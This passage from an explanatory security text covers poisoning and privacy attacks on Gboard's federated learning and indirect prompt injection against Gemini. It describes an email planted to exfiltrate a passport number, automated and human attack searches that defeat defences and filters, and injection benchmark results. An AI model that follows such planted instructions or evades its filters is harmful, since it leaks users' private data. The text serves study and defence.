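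The share of compromised phones matters because the server samples phones at random for each round. If a round uses 1,000 phones and 0.1% of all phones are compromised, the round includes one compromised phone on average, and 37% of rounds include none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If 20% are compromised, a round includes about 200, and in practice every round includes some. Suppose the server scales down any update whose overall size, or norm, exceeds a limit C. One compromised phone can then contribute at most C/1,000 to the average, while 200 together can contribute up to C/5. A defence that works against the smaller contribution may fail against the larger one.

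Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this scaling, called norm-bounding, against the best attacks they could find or design. No attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point in the realistic ranges. More elaborate rules did no better and required far more computation. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several updates, compares every pair of updates, which means 21 million comparisons for 6,500 phones. A cap on how much data each phone may contribute also worked well against data poisoning. In a longer test of norm-bounding, with 5,000 rounds and model poisoning from 0.1% of phones (ten times the realistic limit), accuracy fell by less than 5%.

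They also concluded that a plain average is robust in production, which is harder to accept. The paper's figures are inconsistent. For handwriting recognition with 0.01% of phones compromised, the introduction gives a loss of ten points from model poisoning, and the results section gives two. The experiments also sampled only 25 to 50 phones per round. With 50 phones and 0.01% compromised, about one round in 200 includes an attacker, or two or three rounds in a run of 500. With Gboard's 6,500 phones per round, 48% of rounds would include one. The researchers found that model poisoning of a plain average gets worse as the sample grows, because a single selected attacker can stop the model from learning. The result for norm-bounding should carry over better, since it depends on the attackers' share of a round, which on average does not change with the sample's size.

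The three datasets contained handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records rather than typed text, because real keyboard data is private. The simulated populations ranged from 1,000 to 34,000 phones. In the smallest, 0.01% is a tenth of a phone, so small simulations can represent such rates only roughly.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Their attack, PoisonedFL, broke all eight defences they tried, including norm-bounding and Multi-Krum. Earlier attacks computed a new harmful direction each round, so their effects partly cancelled out across rounds. PoisonedFL randomly chooses at the start which parameters to raise and which to lower, and every fake phone sends updates in that direction until training ends. The attacker needs no information from genuine phones.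 If the model stops moving in the chosen direction, the attacker infers that a defence is filtering out the fake updates and makes them smaller. On handwritten digits with norm-bounding, the attack raised the error rate from 2.3% to 90.3%, about the same as random guessing.

By default, though, the attack used 240 fake phones alongside 1,200 genuine ones, or about 17% of the total. That share is over 1,600 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. Using a set of photographs, Xie and colleagues also tested fewer fake phones, down to 1% of the number of genuine ones. At 5%, PoisonedFL still broke every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

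A persistent push adds up over training in proportion to the attackers' share. If the server limits each update to size C and training lasts 3,000 rounds, fake phones making up 17% of each round can move the model by up to about 500C in their chosen direction. At 0.01%, they can move it by 0.3C, which is less than one phone's full update, while the honest phones keep pulling the model back. PoisonedFL therefore refutes the claim that norm-bounding stops any minority of attackers, but not the narrower claim about production systems.

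Whether the narrower claim covers Gboard depends on how easily someone can add fake phones. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can simulate Android phones on a laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the company keeps out large numbers of fake devices, and say that a company that can't do this should fix the problem before it uses federated learning. Neither paper reports a test of how many fake phones Google would admit.

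The number of phones an attacker needs also depends on the population of the individual model, which can be far smaller than a billion installations. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 830,000 devices were available for the model for Portuguese as used in Portugal. Controlling 0.01% of them would take 83 phones, or about $2,000 at $25 each. An attacker who wanted 5% would need some 40,000, which would be expensive to buy but less expensive to simulate. The attacker's share of the updates may also be larger than its share of the phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that the old system favoured devices that were available often or at unpopular hours, and that only 24% of the available devices contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. A simulated phone that is always "charging" would presumably be among the contributing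 devices.

The tests above also leave out attackers who want to change only particular suggestions, such as the brand name that follows "I want to buy". Shejwalkar and colleagues mention an earlier attack of this type on a next-word model that succeeded more than 90% of the time against plain averaging. These attackers need to change the model much less than attackers who want to ruin it, so a limit that stops general sabotage may not stop a targeted attack.

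### A server that reads individual updates

In federated learning, the text stays on the phone, but the update the phone sends to the server can reveal most of it. Suliman and Leith (2022) demonstrated this in *Two Models are Better than One*, using the next-word model they extracted from the Gboard app. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which runs the training correctly but analyses everything it receives. It has both the model it sent to the phone and the one the phone sent back.

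The model has a dictionary of 9,502 words and keeps one adjustable number for each, called a bias, which makes the word more or less likely overall. Let p(k) be the probability the model gives to word k at some point in the text. Training on that point changes the bias of word k in proportion to

1 − p(k) if the user typed k there, and −p(k) if not.

Words the user typed therefore move up, and all others move slightly down. The server only has to subtract one model from the other and list the words that moved up. When Suliman and Leith trained the model on "learning online is not so private", exactly those six words stood out.

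To recover the word order, they gave the updated model a first word and let it predict the rest, allowing only words from the list. Training on a sentence makes it less surprising to the model, so they ranked the resulting sentences by how much less surprising each had become since the update. On batches of 16 to 256 short text messages, the list of words stayed accurate however long the phone trained. The attack could not recover names and slang outside the dictionary. Adding random noise to each phone's update helped only when there was enough noise to make the model much less useful.

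Secure aggregation defends against this attacker with a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. In a simplified version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three phones hold the values 3, 5 and 4, and their shared numbers are 7 (first and second phones), 2 (first and third) and 9 (second and third). The first phone sends 3 + 7 + 2 = 12, the second 5 − 7 + 9 = 7, and the third 4 − 2 − 9 = −7. Each message looks random, but they add up to 12, the true total. Real protocols must also handle phones that drop out halfway.

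Suliman and Leith noted that Gboard did not yet use secure aggregation in 2022, six years after Google researchers proposed it. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had used it to train two models, one for American English and one for European Spanish, but training was notably slower.

The protocol protects users from a server that follows the rules. A dishonest server could invent all but one of the phones in a round, subtract their updates from the total and read the one that remains. Preventing this requires a system to verify that the other phones are real, and Suliman and Leith object that in practice the company running the server also runs that system. They argue that a user who trusts the company that far gains nothing from federated learning. That goes too far, since an honest company can still suffer a break-in or receive a court order later, and data it never received can't leak. But the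 objection means that secure aggregation can be claimed to protect users from a curious server, not a malicious one.

### What the finished model remembers

Secure aggregation does not protect the final model. Google installs that model on phones, where anyone can examine it, as Suliman and Leith did. If the model has memorised somebody's address, an attacker could extract it even though the updates were securely aggregated.

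In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to a 5-megabyte collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model completed the number when given the first few digits. It was much smaller than the text, so it could not have stored everything, and they stopped training before it began to overfit in the usual sense. Their threat model is an outsider who can send many queries and see the probabilities the model assigns.

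They turned the experiment into a test. Before training, the tester plants phrases with a random part, known as canaries, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. After training, the tester has the model score every phrase of that form and finds the rank of the planted one, where rank 1 is the most probable. With R as the set of possible phrases, the exposure of the planted phrase is

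exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9. In one run, the planted number ranked first, and the model rated it about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. A rank of 1,000 would have given an exposure of about 20. At that rank, the model would hardly ever produce the number unprompted, but an attacker trying candidates in ranked order would reach it on the thousandth guess instead of around the 500-millionth.

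Exposure is a relative measure, and its scores can mislead. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that the maximum depends on the set of candidates, so a score of 13 is the most a four-digit code can reach but a middling result for a nine-digit one. A phrase that the model never saw would land at a random rank, so its exposure would average about 1.4 and would reach 10 by luck only about once in a thousand times. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the test to models that predict people's movements, instead treats an exposure of 0 as the absence of memorisation. Testers therefore need to compare planted phrases with similar ones left out of the training data, particularly when the scores are low.

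The test was useful because it could distinguish models that otherwise looked the same. Carlini and colleagues trained a model in two ways that gave nearly identical accuracy. One version let an attacker extract a phrase that had appeared nine times in the data, while the other memorised far less. Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests text in emails. Xu and colleagues report that a Google team also used it in 2020 on production models trained by federated learning, before the company could offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy. In the original experiments, common remedies such as ending training early did not prevent memorisation. Only differential privacy prevented it, with some loss of accuracy.

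A low exposure shows only that the model did not memorise phrases of this kind when they were planted this many times. Real secrets may be easier to memorise than a random number, for instance because their owner types them every day.

### When an average hides the victims

Membership inference, which means working out whether a given text was in the training data, is a more general way to test for leaks. In the simplest version, the attacker answers yes whenever the model's prediction error on the text is below some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts for which the attacker answers yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts for which they do. Lowering the threshold reduces both rates.

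Researchers have often summarized such attacks by their average accuracy, which can hide serious leaks. Suppose a model was trained on text from 1,000 people. The attack is always right for ten of them, who wrote unusual things, and no better than a coin toss for the other 990. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, which looks like near-perfect privacy even though ten people have no privacy at all. The AUC, used earlier to score attacks on tokenizers, has the same weakness.

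Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr made this criticism in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024). They re-examined five defences that had no mathematical guarantee, using stronger attacks and focusing on the most vulnerable examples. The original evaluations had underestimated the leaks about tenfold. Carefully tuned training with differential privacy did better than all five defences, even at settings so loose that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

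The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, is more informative. It measures the success of an attacker who wants to be confident about a few people, which is usually enough to do harm.

### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training procedure outputs. Let M be the procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in whether they include one particular phone's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

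P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε (epsilon) means the output is about as likely with the phone's data as without it. The term δ (delta) allows for a tiny probability that the limit set by ε fails.

This gives a limit on membership inference directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the phone took part. The left side is then the attacker's true-positive rate and P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, so

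true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The limit holds for every attack and every phone, not just on average. Its strength depends on ε. At a false-positive rate of 1% and with δ negligible, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate to 2.7%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules nothing out because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition with D and D′ exchanged lowers the limit to 99.97%, which still guarantees a user almost no protection.

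Gboard's training achieves differential privacy in two steps. It first clips each phone's update, using the same scaling as norm-bounding, so that no phone can contribute more than C. The server then adds random noise to the sum. Xu and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation at 7C for each parameter, which is enough to hide any one phone's update but not the patterns common to thousands of phones. The privacy guarantee weakens each time the same phone takes part again, so a timer made phones wait between two and six days before returning.

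Xu and colleagues report ε between 5.13 and 9.56, with δ at one in ten billion, for seven models that rank half-typed words. By the formula above, these values promise almost nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. But each pair of ε and δ is only one of many statements that hold for the same training run, and a different measure gives a better idea of the whole. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) describes the guarantee by a single number, ρ, and smaller is again better. When the noise follows a normal distribution, as it does here, the best possible attack has a true-positive rate of at most

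Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A typical model in this group had an ε of 9.01 and a ρ of 0.89. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula limits the true-positive rate to 16%. This is a real limit, although it still lets an attacker do 16 times better than chance.

The next-word prediction models had ρ values from 0.25 to 1.86. The model for Portugal had the weakest guarantee. The country's population is small, so the same phones had to take part in training up to eight times. One of the two models for American English had the strongest guarantee. It drew on an estimated 15 million devices, none of which took part more than twice.

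Differential privacy made the models only slightly less useful. In tests with real users, the private models for five European languages clearly beat the simpler models they replaced, and users accepted the American English suggestions 0.3% to 0.4% less often than those of a model without differential privacy. The defence can also make more data available. SwiftKey, a rival keyboard, had used only typing data from 2018 or earlier because of privacy law, and *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that differential privacy let SwiftKey's developers train on newer text.

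Google's guarantee covers only phones that run the training software correctly, and it leaves out the privacy loss from a modest number of trial runs. It also applies to each device separately, so for someone who types on a phone and a tablet that both take part, ρ is four times as large, and the 16% limit in the example becomes 63%. Protection is weaker still for a secret that ten friends all type. Because the server adds the noise, users also had to trust Google to add it.

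An audit with planted phrases can complement the proof by exposing a faulty implementation. If an attack achieves a 30% true-positive rate at 1% false positives, ε must be at least about ln 30, or 3.4, even if the documented value is lower. The proof is still needed because only it can limit attacks that the testers didn't try.

### Inspecting updates and hiding them

Norm-bounding and Multi-Krum both require the server to see each update, either to measure its size or to compare it with others. Secure aggregation is designed to hide individual updates from the server, which therefore can't tell whether a phone is sending spam, sabotage or an honest update.

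In the version of Gboard with secure aggregation, each phone clips its own update before encrypting it, so the server can't check that the update was clipped. An attacker who only feeds a phone false text is still subject to the limit, but one who has broken into the phone's software can skip the clipping undetected. The protocol's arithmetic doesn't prevent a large change either. The numbers in the sum wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, and Google chose that maximum to be just large enough to hold the sum of every phone's largest permitted value. One phone that ignores its limit can therefore shift a parameter by as much as all the honest phones together. Other users keep their differential privacy, since the noise still covers their clipped updates, but the model may be useless. The reassuring results for norm-bounding assume a server that enforces the bound, so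 they don't apply here.

As a compromise, the server could add up the phones' updates in small groups and inspect each group's total, but a total over ten phones hides much less than one over 6,500. Cryptographers have also designed protocols in which a phone proves that its hidden update is within the limit. These protocols require extra computation, and they would restore norm-bounding but not the defences that compare updates with one another.

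Google has since changed the design. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training text and upload it instead of computing updates themselves. Google's servers do the training inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated computers meant to hide data even from their operator. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to decrypt its text. The servers' hardware provides attestation, which is signed evidence of which software is running, and another protected system releases the keys only to a listed program. Outsiders can read the programs and check that the training includes clipping and added noise.

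The new system improved both privacy and accuracy. The old system gathered contributions from 8.5 million devices for the Japanese model in 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Because all the data is collected before training starts, the program can space out each phone's contributions evenly. An English model trained this way had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use, and performed equally well in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the lower ρ reduces the upper limit on the true-positive rate of membership inference from about 12% to 5%.

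The change also restricts an attacker who controls phones, although Daly and colleagues measured coverage, privacy and typing quality, not resistance to poisoning. A hacked phone can still upload false text, but it can no longer send an arbitrary update, because the server's program computes and clips the update. The attacker also cannot adapt to the model as it develops, since they have to upload everything before training begins. PoisonedFL relies on both arbitrary updates and adaptation during training, so it would not work in its present form. This leaves the weaker of the two attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. The program could also look for suspicious uploads without showing them to anyone at Google, which would largely end the conflict between inspecting uploads and keeping them private. Attackers could read such a filter if it were part of the published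 program, so a test of it would have to use adaptive attacks.

In return, users have to trust the hardware. In 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, by Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, still described the method as keeping typed text on each user's device. The text now leaves the phone encrypted, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of protected hardware has known weaknesses. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, though the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis. Someone who broke the hardware's isolation before the keys expired could read what people typed, without having to reconstruct it from changes in a model.

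## Gemini reading a user's email and calendar

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, which runs on a family of large language models of the same name. If a user allows it, the assistant can search their Gmail, look up their calendar events and send email for them. The assets to protect are the private information in those accounts and the assistant's correct behaviour.

Gboard's privacy problems came from training on private text, but the threat to Gemini's users arises after training, whenever the assistant works for them. Gemini reads their private text alongside text that strangers have sent them, and it can send messages to anyone.

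In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a report on how it attacks its own models to measure this threat. The researchers defined their attacker precisely enough that almost every part of the definition became a setting in the test.

### A planted email

Suppose a user mentions their passport number while talking to the assistant and later asks for a summary of their latest email. A stranger wrote that email and hid instructions in it for the assistant to find the passport number and send it to the stranger's address.

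To answer the request, the assistant calls a tool, which is a function that other software runs for it. The software fetches the email and appends its text to the conversation in the model's input. The model then generates its next output, which may be a summary or another tool call. If it generates a call that emails the passport number to the stranger, the software runs that too. The assistant already had permission to read and send email, so nobody had to break into the account.

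This is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker emails the user instead of writing to the assistant directly. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and can read each refusal and try again. The sender of a planted email does not know when the assistant will read it or what the user will have asked for, and learns the outcome only if a stolen number arrives.

### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

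Let h be the conversation so far, s a secret in it, u the user's latest request and t the text that the attacker plants. The attacker chooses t to maximise

P[ the assistant, given h, u and t, sends s to the attacker ].

The probability is calculated across conversations, secrets and requests that the attacker cannot see, so a single text has to work on many different people. Instructions that work on someone who has just booked a flight may fail on someone arranging a dentist's appointment. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* notes that this is harder than getting the assistant to misbehave in some unspecified way, because the text must extract whatever secret the conversation contains.

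The attacker controls only t and cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the model or its tools. The threat model allows them to practise beforehand with either black-box or grey-box access. With black-box access, they submit a conversation containing their text and see what the assistant does. With grey-box access, they also see the probability the model assigned to a particular output.

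The probabilities help the attacker because most early attempts fail. Suppose one wording triggers the harmful tool call once in 100,000 tries and another once in 10,000. A black-box attacker who tries each wording 100 times will almost certainly see no successes with either, and can't tell which is better. A grey-box attacker can immediately see the tenfold improvement from the probabilities and build on the better wording.

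Black-box access is easy to get, since anyone can open a Gemini account and email injections to themselves. Grey-box access is less realistic against the consumer app, which does not show these probabilities. Assuming grey-box access serves the same purpose as assuming white-box access in tests of image classifiers.

### From the threat model to a test

The researchers used synthetic conversations to stand in for the unknown user. Each contains an invented secret, such as a passport number, and ends with an ordinary request that makes the assistant retrieve the planted text. Real conversations would have been more realistic, but using them would have meant running an attack program on people's private mail.

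The program develops its text on one set of conversations, and the researchers score that text on another set with different secrets. Otherwise, the text could score well by exploiting details of the first set, which a real attacker would never see.

An attack counts as successful only if the assistant sends the complete secret to the attacker's address, so a few lines of code can check the result. Many other tests use a language model to judge whether an attack worked, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the judge as well as the target. They checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

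Under the strict rule, the rate also leaves out partial leaks. If the assistant sent eight digits of a nine-digit number, the attack would count as a failed one, although the attacker would have only ten numbers left to try. The attack would also count as a failed one if the assistant followed the planted instructions but sent the wrong detail. A low rate therefore shows that the assistant seldom leaked a complete secret, and a tester would need a different count to measure how often it followed planted instructions.

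The other settings are the scenario and the number of queries the attack program may make. The scenario determines where the planted text appears, such as in an email or a calendar entry. Queries cost money, so the number allowed expresses the attacker's capability as a budget.

### Automated attacks for under $10

Google wants the attacks in its tests to be as strong as possible because, it says, weak ones "do little to inform us" about a system's susceptibility. The researchers used several kinds of automated search, which differ mainly in the feedback they need.

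Two kinds of attack use the target model's probabilities. In an actor-critic attack, a second language model proposes injections and revises them using the target's score for how likely each is to work. Beam search starts from a plain injection, makes many small changes to it and keeps the ones that raise the score. A third kind, tree search, needs only black-box access. A language model writes several variants of an injection, the program discards the unpromising ones, and the rest become the starting points for the next set.

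Against Gemini 2.0 with no added defences, the researchers could produce successful injections for less than $10 each. This figure covers the queries but presumably not the work of writing the attack program, which can be reused. An injection that succeeds on conversations not used to develop it doesn't need adjusting for each victim, so an attacker can pay for it once and send the same email to any number of people. If a defence made the search a hundred times more expensive, it would still cost less than $1,000.

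### Eight defences around Gemini 2.0

The researchers next tested eight defences that work without retraining the model. These included Spotlighting, which marks trusted text, and a warning in the prompt that retrieved material may contain instructions the model should ignore. In another, self-reflection, the model checks its own response for signs of an attack before the assistant acts on it, which adds time and computing to every request.

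Each defence was tested against static and adaptive versions of the attacks. The static version used injections that the program had developed against the undefended model. For the adaptive version, the program ran the search again with the defence in place. The adaptive version did as well as or better than the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack.

In the other eight, the attacker did worse after adapting. As with thermometer encoding, this suggests a weak attack rather than a strong defence. The search may get stuck on poor wordings, stop too early or be unlucky, so the higher of the two rates is the one to use for each pairing.

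The researchers compared the eight defences in a single scenario, so the ranking may differ in other scenarios. For example, an instruction to distrust emails might do little against text in a calendar entry.

### Training Gemini 2.5 on attacks

Google DeepMind tried to build the defence into Gemini 2.5 itself. Its automated red-teaming system, a program that attacks the company's own models, generated effective injections for a large set of realistic scenarios (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company then trained Gemini further on these examples to ignore the planted instructions and do what the user had asked.

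This is a version of the adversarial training that kept working when most other image defences failed. Gradients make the search for damaging pixel changes quick and fairly reliable, but searching for damaging text is slow and often misses the best attack, so the model trains against attacks weaker than the worst case.

The training worked well against existing attacks, whose success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind also reports no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

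When the researchers ran the searches again on the new model, one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. The training had made old injections far less effective but had not removed the weakness they exploited.

The report describes the improvement as a 47% reduction in attack success, but its results table suggests that this figure is the average fall in percentage points, not a relative reduction. If attacks initially succeeded 60% of the time, a relative reduction of 47% would leave a success rate of about 32%, while a fall of 47 percentage points would leave 13%. The report's wording therefore seems to understate the average improvement.

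An average over attacks is a strange measure of security, because an attacker can choose the best one. The more relevant figure for Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario is the best attack's success rate, which is 94.6%.

Combining the training with a warning in the prompt cut that 94.6% to 6.2%. The trained model may be better at acting on such a warning, in which case the two defences work better together than their separate results suggest. This is the best result in the report and a good reason to use both. It may not last, though, because the warning is a fixed piece of text that an attacker can practise against. Adaptive attacks have since beaten other prompt-based defences that had even lower attack success rates in static tests. Google DeepMind says that no model is completely immune.

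### The model and the product

All these figures describe the model, whereas people use a product with further defences around it. The tests left those out. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists five:

- Classifiers look for injections in the material that Gemini retrieves.
- "Security thought reinforcement" adds reminders to the prompt to stick to the user's task.
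- Another component removes suspicious links and formatting that could carry data out.
- The assistant asks the user to confirm certain actions.
- Notifications tell users about attacks that Google has blocked.

Multiplying the attack success rates for the two layers assumes that injections that fool the model are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. Under that assumption, if an injection fools the model 94.6% of the time and the classifier misses 10% of injections, the combined success rate would be about 9.5%. An attacker who optimises against both layers at once will look for injections that defeat both, so the actual rate could be higher.

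Unlike defences that rely on the model to recognise an attack, user confirmation can work even when the model is fooled. An assistant tricked into emailing a stranger must still show the user the email before sending it. But a user who has approved twenty harmless emails that week may not read the next one. Other designs extend this approach by limiting what injected text can make an assistant do, whether or not the model recognises the attack.

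Google DeepMind's test also left out some of the harms an attacker could cause through the product. Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Gemini through emails and calendar invitations. Their attack begins when the user asks the assistant about messages or events. The attacker could then switch on appliances in the user's home, record the user on video through Zoom or find the user's location through the web browser. The test would not have counted any of these as a success, because no secret is sent out by email.

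After the researchers disclosed the attacks, Google added defences against them. Nassi and colleagues then reassessed the risk and found that it could fall to between "very low" and "medium". These are expert ratings and can't be compared with a success rate, but they apply to the deployed system, including its guardrails and actual tools.

Google says it keeps searching for new attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its suite of office software, through internal and external programmes. This work is needed whenever Gemini gains a new tool. If Google connects the assistant to a door lock, for example, an email test with passport numbers will give the same result as before, even though an attack could now do more harm.

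### Twelve defences and 500 human attackers

Google DeepMind used only automated adaptive attacks and chose which defences to test. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that overturned the results of 12 published defences, tested a wider range of attacks and defences. Six of its fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper covers defences against both jailbreaks and injections and sorts them into four groups, three of which resemble something Google uses for Gemini.

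Prompting defences such as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add instructions or markers to the input. Adaptive search beat both, and the researchers noticed no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and without them.

The group closest to Gemini 2.5 is models trained on examples of attacks. Attacks on one such model, MetaSecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time with AgentDojo's static injections and 96% of the time with an adaptive search. Gemini 2.5 had a similar gap, between 18% and 94.6%, although the tests differ too much to compare the numbers closely. Nasr and colleagues attribute such failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks at every step has made image classifiers truly robust, and only against the kind of attack used in training.

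Four of the defences were filters that inspect text and block anything suspicious. One was Model Armor, which Google sells to businesses and which the researchers used to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search for attacks used each filter's decision and, where available, its confidence score. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two others, and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like routine office policy. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of real office policy, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

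The last group relies on the attacker not knowing something. MELON runs the assistant a second time on the same retrieved material, but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the second run produces the same tool calls as the first, they must have come from the material and not from the user, so MELON reports an injection. An attack that knew nothing about this succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. With full knowledge of MELON, the search soon found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would have been worth 19 percentage points, and only until somebody published it. (MELON's designers had published it.)

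The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Participants broke every defence they were asked to attack, even with limited information and feedback. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These counts can't be used to rank the defences, since some may have received more attempts than others.

On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A case counted as broken if any participant broke it, so a typical participant may well have done worse than the program. The collective figure is still the right comparison for a company with millions of users, because a single attacker can find a working text and share it.

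Google DeepMind's figure of 6.2% for the trained model with a warning is the rate that automated searches achieved, and people may find injections that those searches miss. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of every defence. They add that even if determined testers fail to break a defence, that doesn't prove it is secure.

### Injection results for Gemini 4 and its rivals

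Gemini has since advanced two generations. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model, on 28 October 2026. According to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), the company at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. This matters for the threat model because an attacker who can't query a model can't test injections on it and has to hope that those developed on other models will work.

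The most up-to-date comparison of leading models comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by a company that sells AI security. Its tasks resemble long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor inserts attacks into them that it has generalised from real ones found by its own researchers. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems. The results for seven of the 22 models, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

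| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The differences between the top and bottom models are far too large to be chance, but neighbouring models are harder to separate. The intervals for Carbon and Argon overlap heavily, as do those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

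All the published percentages fit 210 runs per model, which would be five runs of each of 42 test cases. On that reading, Carbon's 2.4% is five successes and Argon's 4.3% is nine. Carbon's five successes could have come from five different attacks that each worked once in five tries. They could also have come from a single attack that worked every time, which would give an attacker who found it a reliable way in. Repeated runs of the same case also tend to have similar results, so the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty.

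Newer models aren't always harder to attack. Half of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 31.4% against its predecessor, Kimi K3. For xAI's models, the success rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. Resistance to injection seems to depend heavily on whether a developer has worked on it, not just on the model's general ability.

PromptArmor's attacker applies techniques that have worked on real systems to new tasks, which makes it stronger than one who copies old injections from a public list. PromptArmor says that no other benchmark it knows of has succeeded against Carbon. But generating test cases from known attacks and running them on 22 models is still closer to a static test than to a search optimised against one model and its defences. The gap between Carbon's 2.4% and the 94.6% for Gemini 2.5 therefore doesn't show that the problem has almost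 gone away. The fairer comparison is with the 18% that older attacks achieved on Gemini 2.5, though the tasks and goals there are also different.

PromptArmor also ran every model at medium effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The results might differ at another setting or in another kind of work, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6.

The security company Gray Swan ran the public contest that CAISI wrote about, in which the attackers were human. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts, an average of nearly 600 per person and about 21,000 per model. Contestants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, so an obvious theft that would have counted in Google DeepMind's test would not have counted here. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American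 and British government institutes.

The contest's success rates are the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, counting contestants' clumsy first ones. A rate of 1% could mean that every contestant succeeds once in a hundred tries, or that a few experts succeed often and the rest never do. The second case is much worse for a company worried about a skilled attacker. The results appeared in March 2026, before Gemini 4, so they can't confirm or correct PromptArmor's ranking of the newest models.

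Future AGI, another vendor of AI testing tools, says Google's own evidence for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a Gray Swan injection test. Future AGI describes the result as an improvement but still advises developers to treat retrieved text as untrusted, whichever model they use. PromptArmor's figures support this advice. If a criminal sent an injection to 1,000 companies and it worked at Carbon's average rate, it would compromise about 24 of them.

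## Assistants built so that injected text cannot choose their actions

Google's defences for Gemini are mostly meant to stop the model from following injected instructions, but some injections still work. Designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what it can make the assistant do when that happens.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state this as a rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can follow the rule with current language models. An agent with a single job is more likely to follow it, because its designers know which actions the job needs and can remove the rest.

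### From threat to design in ten applications

The paper describes ten applications, states who might attack each one and how, and compares several designs for each. One is a database assistant that answers questions such as how salaries vary within a department. A language model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and reads the rows that come back. It then writes Python code to analyse or plot them, and repeats these steps until it judges the answer good enough.

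The attacker may be the user or anyone who can write to the database. For example, a customer could type instructions into the delivery notes of an order. When the model reads that row, it might copy or delete other records, or write Python code that attacks the server.

In the safer design, the model writes both the query and the analysis code without seeing the rows. Ordinary software runs the query, feeds the rows to the code and shows the user the result. The instructions in the delivery notes are harmless because no language model reads them.

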